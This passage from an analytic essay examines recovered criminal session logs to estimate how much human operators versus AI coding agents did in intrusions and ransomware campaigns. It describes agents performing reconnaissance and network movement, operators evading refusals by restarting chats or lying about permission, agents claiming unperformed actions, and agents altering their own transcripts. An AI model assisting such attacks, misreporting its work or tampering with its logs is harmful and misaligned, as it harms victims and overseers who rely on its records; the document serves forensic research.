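| Choices of target or method | 5 / 8 | 62.5% | How much of the direction came from the operator? |
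| Commands in the agent's log alone | 0 / 94 | 0% | How many of the commands in that log did the operator type? |

The AI did 94% of the work if work is measured by the number of commands. Of the four measures, this is the closest to Gambit's 75%. It helps a defender estimate how much activity one person can generate, but it is a bad guide to how much the person needed to know, since one of the six manual commands unpacked the archive that held the secret string.

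The 40% is more useful for estimating how many sessions one operator could supervise. The agent could keep working while the operator read, so the other 60% isn't the agent's share of the work. The shares of 3% to 5% calculated from Anthropic's two examples also measure the operator's attention, but they divide the operator's minutes by the combined time of operator and agent instead of by elapsed time.

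The share of choices comes closest to showing whether the agent could have managed without direction, but it is also the easiest to change by redefining the unit. If a coder counted each of the agent's 94 commands as a separate choice of method and still counted 5 choices for the operator, the human share would fall from 62.5% to about 5%. Coders should therefore set the threshold for a choice before they label the trace, and apply it equally to the agent and the operator. Even with a good definition, choosing the wrong server counts as much as choosing the right one, so the share shows who directed the session but not how well.

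The 0% appears when the terminal history and screen recording are lost and only the agent's log survives. Losing those records also lowers the human share of choices, because one of the operator's five choices was the manual command that unpacked the archive, and a coder would see only the other four. If the coder omits the missing choice, the human share is 4 of 7, or 57%. If the coder credits it to the agent, which found the files four minutes later, the share is 4 of 8, or 50%.

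An investigator who has only the agent's log should record the number of manual commands as "unknown", because the log might look the same whether the operator typed none or 600.

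## OALABS, Cisco Talos and Aurora: reading session logs recovered from criminals

Security researchers sometimes obtain criminals' full session logs, usually because the criminals made a mistake. Three collections analysed in 2026 contain operators' messages to their agents, and one also includes commands typed by hand. Such logs are much richer evidence than a published percentage, but it is often unclear who wrote a message or how much of the record is missing.

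The largest collection comes from OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June. An attacker had been running Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from someone else's server. The owner discovered the intrusion and copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine.

In August, Cisco Talos, a threat research group, described files from many operators. Later that month, Gambit Security and CloudSEK (2026) reported on Aurora, a gang that encrypts organisations' files and demands payment. Its operators used an agent in Cursor, a coding tool that can run models from several companies.

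| Collection | What survived |
|---|---|
| OALABS | Over 1,000 sessions, with prompts, tool use and the models' reasoning |
| Talos, Portuguese-speaking operator | 64 sessions with more than 500 shell actions |
| Talos, French-speaking operator | Instruction and permission files, programs and their output, but no conversation |
| Aurora | 28 chat sessions, terminal history and files of results |

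### Establishing who wrote a message

The Claude installation that OALABS examined had belonged to a software developer, who used it for website design and other harmless projects. The attacker copied it, with its old session logs, instead of installing a new one. According to OALABS, the attacker broke into the developer's machine on February 2, 2026 and copied everything to another server on February 16. The developer may still have been working during those two weeks, so a reader can't always tell from the date alone which of them sent a message.

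Mixing up the two people would distort any measure of how closely the attacker directed the agent. These figures are invented:

| Period | Messages | Agent commands | Commands per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break-in | 250 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Between the break-in and the copying | 50 | 400 | 8 |
| After the copying | 100 | 2,000 | 20 |
| All periods | 400 | 3,400 | 8.5 |

The attacker's own messages after the copying led to an average of 20 commands each. A researcher who credited all 400 messages to the attacker would get 8.5 commands per message, and would think the attacker stepped in more than twice as often as they actually did for the same amount of work.

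An account name doesn't prove who was using the account either. Kramer warns that a stolen access token, a piece of data that keeps a user logged in, may let someone else act as that user. It's better to start with each session's date, project folder, language and subject, then compare them with the server's login records if those survive.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the attacker once asked Claude to edit a CV containing their full name and later revealed a home internet address. OALABS used these and other clues to work out who the attacker probably was. The clues are strong evidence of who ran the sessions they appear in, but weaker evidence of who ran the rest, especially since the attacker also kept other stolen Claude installations in archives.

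A coder should therefore label the source of each message as the attacker, the previous owner, software or unknown, and calculate every result with and without the unknown messages. In the invented example, adding the 50 unknown messages to the attacker's 100 lowers the number of commands per message from 20 to 16.

OALABS reports that the agents recorded ten policy violations, meaning blocked requests, in more than 1,000 "attacker sessions". But it gives the same figure for all the sessions it collected, which included the developer's old sessions. If 300 of 1,000 sessions were the developer's, the attacker's rate would be 1.4 blocks per 100 sessions instead of 1. Both rates are low, so OALABS's point that the safeguards rarely stopped the attacker still stands.

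### Sorting a thousand sessions with a model

OALABS had too many sessions to sort comfortably by hand, so it had Claude build a log-analysis tool called ASF Triage. The researchers used it to put the sessions in chronological order, which helped them recognise the developer's earlier work. Where OALABS introduces the tool, it doesn't mention checking the output against a person's reading of the same logs.

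That is a fairly small problem for sorting by date, because anyone can compare a few results with the original files. The main danger is a systematic error, because a program applies the same rule to every file. If it mislabels one type of agent message as human, it will do so throughout the collection, as Kramer's parser did at first.

Labels that require judgement need a more careful check. OALABS reports that the attacker supplied only vague prompts "in many cases", but to turn that into a percentage, a person or model would have to decide which of thousands of messages were vague. A labelling model may also refuse to read some sessions because they involve hacking. OALABS ran into several policy violations just while building its tool. If a model does refuse, the missing labels will probably be concentrated in the sessions with the most serious attacks.

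There is little published evidence on how well models agree with people when they label agent transcripts. Xi and colleagues' two reviewers agreed with GPT-5.2 on 12 of 15 contest conversations, but the reviewers worked together and the sample was tiny. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a much larger collection of about 1,300 long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Its three researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The classifier confused two of their message categories so often that they merged them in the published chart, which made the count more trustworthy but removed a distinction they had wanted to make.

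A model whose labels usually match people's can still badly miscount rare acts. Suppose operators correct the agent in 50 of 1,000 sessions. A model finds 40 of them (80%) but also wrongly labels 38 of the other 950 (4%). Its labels are right in 95% of sessions, yet it counts 78 sessions with a correction instead of 50. Positive agreement, which ignores sessions correctly labelled as having no correction, is only 0.63.

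Researchers can adjust the total if they know the model's error rates:

True share = (labelled share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, (7.8% − 4%) / (80% − 4%) gives 5%, which is correct. To estimate the two rates, people have to label a random sample of sessions themselves, including sessions where the model found nothing. If an act is rare, they have to label many sessions to find enough examples. The model missed 10 corrections in the 922 sessions it did not flag, so a random sample of 100 of those sessions would contain about one missed correction. The formula also assumes that the error rates stay the same, which may not be true if the model was tested on English sessions and the rest are in Russian or Turkish.

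### What short orders and corrections show

The OALABS attacker preferred orders as brief as "recon this" and let Claude choose the steps. The researchers conclude that the agent supplied much of the structure and skill that the attacker seemed to lack. The attacker's careless mistakes support this conclusion, but the short orders alone are weak evidence, because an experienced tester might also write "recon this", knowing which steps the agent would take and which results would look wrong.

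An operator's questions are usually better evidence of what they know. The Portuguese-speaking operator in Talos's collection was comfortable with common testing tools but repeatedly asked how to run code the agent had written, and needed basic web concepts explained. Talos therefore describes this person as a junior-to-intermediate security practitioner with less programming experience. That seems a reasonable reading of 64 sessions, although people ask only about things they notice they don't understand.

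The number of sessions is a poor guide to how much work an operator handed over. The Portuguese-speaking operator's sessions averaged about eight shell actions each (500 / 64). In another Talos case, a Chinese-speaking operator's agent performed more than 4,200 tool actions in two sessions, or about 2,100 per session. Most of those were shell commands, so counting tool actions instead of shell actions can't explain much of the gap. The Portuguese-speaking operator started new conversations more often. A restart can also follow a refusal, as it often did with Aurora, so several sessions may belong to one attempt at a task.

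A third operator ran a large bulk-email system and gave the agent instructions as vague as "u do it", but regularly caught false or implausible results. The operator questioned a report that showed 2,050 messages sent and exactly 2,050 delivered, and at one point asked the agent to reconstruct who had changed what and when. Talos considers the operator skilled at running email campaigns but not at writing software. The operator could make these corrections without reading the code because they relied on knowing what believable results look like. A codebook that records what knowledge each correction relied on would capture this skill, which an overall rating of "low-skilled" would hide.

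The agent spent a substantial share of the same five sessions repairing faults that its own earlier changes had caused, which makes command counts harder to interpret. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands, 60 of them to repair its own mistakes, and the operator types 20. The operator's share is 9% of all commands (20 / 220), but 12.5% (20 / 160) without the repairs. The 9% figure correctly describes activity, but it would be a misleading measure of how much work the agent saved the operator.

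One would-be bug hunter kept telling the agent to be creative and try harder but suggested no target or method. Like 0ca's messages to stalled agents, such messages count as interventions, but a coder should label them "encouragement", separate from redirections.

Operators' statements about their purpose need even more caution, because operators often lie to the agent about it. Talos couldn't establish whether all of the Portuguese-speaking operator's work had permission. A test environment, spreadsheets and a security company's report suggested that the work was genuine consultancy. But the operator also tested passwords on infrastructure after acknowledging that it didn't belong to the target. A coder should record a claim of permission as something the operator told the agent, and look elsewhere for evidence that it was true.

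### What settings show without a conversation

For the French-speaking operator, Talos recovered no conversation at all. It had a standing instruction file, a permission file with 121 pre-approved command patterns, and the programs and output that the operation left behind. Researchers can still infer quite a lot from such files:

| Evidence | What it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
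| Standing instructions, such as starting 3–5 research agents before writing any code | Someone wanted every session to work this way | Whether the agent obeyed, and how often the operator stepped in |
| 121 pre-approved patterns | Matching commands could run without a prompt | How many such commands ran |
| A checkpoint at line 18,222,511 of a target list | A program had worked through a very long list | Whether the operator or the agent started it |
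| Output files named after 54 targets | The programs collected material under those names | Who chose the targets, and whether all the material was real |

The number of human decisions can't be inferred from the 121 patterns. The operator may have made 121 decisions by answering a separate prompt for each rule, or perhaps only one by pasting in a ready-made list. The file's earlier versions or modification dates would help, since rules that accumulated over weeks are more likely to reflect separate decisions.

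The authorship of the instructions is also uncertain, because coding agents can edit these files. Talos says the operator wrote them, but also observes that the headings and instructions are in English while the working notes are in French. The French notes are better evidence of the operator's own words, and the English parts could be the agent's wording of the operator's request. *AgentDFIR*, an open-source investigation tool, tries to trace each line of an instruction file to the session that added it and to determine whether a person's message or a tool's output prompted the change. That method needs the session logs, which are missing here.

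The instruction file also records that the user directed the agent by voice. Keyboard logs would have omitted much of that direction, and a researcher who measured active time by typing would have found almost no operator activity.

Finding an agent on a criminal's server doesn't prove that the agent helped with the crime. Talos found AI throughout the servers of a Turkish-speaking operator who ran hidden cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's computers. The recovered conversations show the agent doing general server maintenance and discussing a plan for several AI workers that the operator would direct by phone message, though Talos found no evidence that this system ever worked. The conversations don't directly connect the agent to creating or deploying the mining software. An analyst who had only the settings and the finished mining programs might easily have credited the programs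 to the agent.

### How Aurora's operators directed the agent

The Aurora logs contain both broad and detailed orders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, the operators first gave the agent credentials or existing access to a victim's network. Sometimes they then stated only an objective, such as "tell me what rights the user has". At other times they named the tool to use or told the agent to follow a plan generated earlier.

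The agent chooses the method when the operator gives only an objective, and the operator chooses it by naming a tool. An order to follow an earlier plan is harder to code because the choice depends on who wrote the plan. CloudSEK lists the plans made in Cursor among the material the operator wrote, all of it in Russian, but also describes the operator using Cursor to draft and reason through attacks. The agent could have written a Russian plan in answer to a Russian request, so the language helps identify the operator but can't show whose idea the plan was. Coders should look for the message where each part of the plan first appeared.

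Operators also set limits. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes instructions obtained by the security company Sophos, including one in which an operator told the agent to stop trying a particular approach and use less noticeable ones. This is a redirection, and it might affect hundreds of later actions. If the operator starts a new chat, they may have to repeat the limit because the agent no longer has it. Repeated limits would raise the count of redirections without any new decision by the operator, so coders should mark them separately from new ones.

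CloudSEK found no internet addresses or domains from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, in three months of target lists, scans and results. Such a consistent absence is good evidence of another limit that a human set deliberately. It doesn't show whether the operator told the agent about the limit or removed those targets beforehand.

Accounts differ on how much the operators steered the agents. Markovic reports that the agents moved through networks with little input, while people controlled the initial break-in and the ransomware deployment. CloudSEK found unusually sustained back-and-forth in the recovered sessions. Both could be right if the operators supervised some attacks much more closely than others, in which case an average for all 28 sessions would hide the variation.

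Gambit's researchers found that most commands did not achieve their objective on the first attempt. After several rounds of changes, some attempts succeeded, while others ended with only a report of what the agent had tried. The quoted passage doesn't establish who made the changes. The failures show persistence by the agent if it read the errors and adjusted its own scripts, but close human direction if the operator supplied each change. A useful event table would therefore have one row per attempt, with the result, the next change and who proposed it.

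The failure rate also has no baseline. People attacking an unfamiliar network by hand often fail too, and a failed command that takes ten seconds may not set the operator back. Frequent first failures don't show that the agent was a poor assistant without data on the time spent and the number of attempts an unaided person would need.

### An estimate of 30 to 50 percent

Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, said the agent "probably helps them get 30, 40, 50 percent faster", according to a Reuters report carried by Ynetnews, *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies*. This is an informed estimate, but the article gives no timed comparison to support it. The Reuters journalists reviewed some of the chat data but couldn't independently establish how much the agent had helped with the break-ins.

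The figure is also ambiguous. A six-hour task would take four hours if the operator works 50% faster, but three hours if the agent cuts the time by 50%.

The recovered files cover attacks with and without the agent, so researchers could roughly compare the time from first access to an agreed milestone in each victim's network. However, the operator chose when to use the agent, and may have saved it for easy networks or turned to it when stuck. The operator also gained experience over the months, which would make later attacks faster even without AI. Even the developers in METR's trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed, so an outsider's impression from chat logs is weak evidence until someone measures the effect.

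### Comparing chat logs with shell history

The Aurora operator left their home directory open to anyone on the internet, and CloudSEK found a shell history there, which is the list of commands that a terminal program saves for a user. Together with the other files, it shows activity against more than 20 organisations between April and July. Gambit's account of the agent's use covers ten victims. If those ten are among CloudSEK's, the chats leave out at least half of the organisations the operator attacked.

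The directory contained extensive manual work. CloudSEK says the operator ran the same sequence of steps against each network and saved the results under the same naming convention. The operator also maintained a private collection of custom software modules with documentation in Russian. A researcher who read only the chats, where the operator asks an agent for help, could easily underestimate the operator's existing skills.

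Comparing the two kinds of record also helps to check dates. Ynetnews reports that the chats ran from April 8 to May 21, while CloudSEK places the use of Cursor in the "final weeks" of the operator's history. If that history continued until July, the final weeks should fall after the last chat. There may have been later chats that Gambit didn't have, or CloudSEK may have been referring to a history that ended earlier. The dates matter because CloudSEK believes the operator was increasingly relying on the agent. If the operator stopped using it in May, they may instead have tried it for six weeks and given it up.

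To combine the records, an analyst has to match individual commands:

| Chat log | Shell history | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the command and received output | No entry | The agent did the work |
| The agent suggested the command in text | The same command a few minutes later | The operator carried out the agent's idea |
| Nothing | A command | The operator worked alone, or a chat is missing |
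| The operator pastes in output | The matching command shortly before | The operator worked by hand, then asked for help |
| The agent claims success but ran nothing | No entry | Nobody has shown that it happened |

The first row depends on the software. Many shells save history only when a person uses them interactively, so an agent's commands often leave no entry. Some tools, however, send the agent's commands through a terminal that does save them. Analysts should test this on a copy of the same software before treating every entry as manual.

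Suppose an agent in an isolated lab runs 90 commands and the shell history contains another 30 that the operator ran. The agent had just suggested 12 of those 30, and the operator thought of the other 18. The human share is 25% by who ran the commands (30 / 120) and 15% by who thought of them (18 / 120), but it would appear to be zero from the chat log alone.

Shell history has gaps too. It usually omits output, so a failed command looks the same as a successful one. A single entry can also start a script that runs for hours. History is recorded per account, and several people can share an account. CloudSEK describes one operator, while Ynetnews refers to "one or more" hackers in the chats.

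Agreement between the published reports adds less confidence than it seems to, because Gambit and CloudSEK apparently worked from the same exposed directory, as Markovic notes. Two teams reading the same files can catch each other's misinterpretations, but if someone had altered the files beforehand, both would repeat the false information.

### Logs that someone can edit or delete

Claude Code stores its transcripts as ordinary files on the user's computer. *Lab Notes*, a post on a security blog, points out that they have no protection against tampering, so anyone who controls the machine can change or delete them. An operator might remove embarrassing sessions, or an intruder might erase signs of a break-in. METR found that some AI agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful alterations.

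AgentDFIR calculates a digital fingerprint of each file during copying, so investigators can detect even a tiny later change. This is useful in a dispute about how they handled the evidence, but it can't show whether the log was accurate when they collected it.

To confirm that an action occurred, researchers need a second record from outside the agent. AgentDFIR compares transcripts with the operating system's own activity records and labels each action. A human request is only "requested", and a model's claim that something happened is "reported". An action becomes "observed" when the transcript contains the tool call, and "corroborated" when an independent record confirms it. If the independent evidence shows that the action didn't occur, it is "contradicted". This last label needs care, because a system record that was switched off at the time will also contain no sign of the action.

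These levels would improve many summaries of criminal logs. In Talos's email case, the agent drafted a series of campaign messages, but Talos states that the logs contain no confirmation that anyone sent them. The OALABS logs contain the agent's suggestions for making money from stolen data, but Help Net Security reports that it's unclear from the logs whether the attacker earned any. A coder can credit the agent with writing the drafts and suggestions, but shouldn't count them as completed stages of an attack.

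Deletion can be harder to handle than editing. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a server from which an operator started 105 attack projects in six days in September. Someone or something had deleted 57 of them before Gambit's analysis. Gambit counted at least 27 compromised companies in the period. If each project had one target and all 27 successes came from the 48 surviving projects, the success rate would be 56% for those 48, but for all 105 it could be anywhere from 26%, if every deleted project had failed, to 80%, if every one had succeeded. The reason for the deletions matters because an operator might delete failures to save space or successes to hide evidence.

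Sela's team checked the agents' claims against stolen data on the server and against websites that still carried the attackers' code. The claims the team could check were accurate, so it also gave some credit to unverified claims if the logs contained supporting responses from the victims' systems. That is reasonable for an early report, and Sela warns that there may be some errors. But successful attacks leave more evidence than failed ones, so the claims that researchers can verify are probably more accurate than the rest.

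Researchers can use billing records to estimate how much is missing from the logs. The operator's account with a service that sells access to AI models showed $7,005.71 of spending over four weeks. If the surviving logs for that period accounted for only $3,500 at the service's prices, about half of the model use would be missing from them. Researchers can't recover the missing messages this way, but they can avoid treating a partial record as complete.

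### Only some operators leave logs behind

All three collections exist because someone was careless. The OALABS attacker put the agents on a server whose real owner could copy everything. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers accidentally exposed the files Talos studied. The Aurora operator's home directory needed no password. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes another exposed server, with over 13,000 files. Operators who protect their servers or regularly delete their logs rarely appear in this kind of research.

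Carelessness may be linked to the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Suppose 800 careful operators make 70% of the choices in their sessions, and 200 careless operators make 30% in theirs. If researchers find logs from 1% of the careful group and 20% of the careless group, they have logs from 8 careful operators and 40 careless ones.

| Group | Operators | Logs found | Operator's share of choices |
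|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 800 | 8 | 70% |
| Careless | 200 | 40 | 30% |
| Average over all operators | | | 62% |
| Average in the recovered logs | | | 37% |

The result in this example is wrong by 25 percentage points, even though every log is complete and every label is correct. More logs from exposed servers wouldn't reduce the error, because they would have the same bias.

The bias could run in the opposite direction if careful operators tend to be experts who have automated nearly everything and rarely intervene, while careless ones tend to be beginners who have to intervene often. Talos found sophisticated operators in the exposed files, so poor security isn't limited to novices. It also chose its examples to show a broad range of behaviour, so the number of novices and experts in its report can't be used to estimate how common each group is.

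Long campaigns are also more likely to appear. Researchers have far more chances to find a server that stays exposed for four months than one that is up for two days. They will usually miss an operator who uses an agent once, succeeds and shuts everything down.

AI companies' records include operators who never expose a server but, as in the GTG-1002 case, omit work done outside the company's models. If researchers could match even a few recovered servers with the provider's records for the same accounts, they could count the sessions missing from each. A provider could also compare the accounts behind exposed servers with other accounts it has banned for hacking, using simple measures such as commands per message. A large difference would show that the recovered logs are unrepresentative, at least of the criminals the provider catches.
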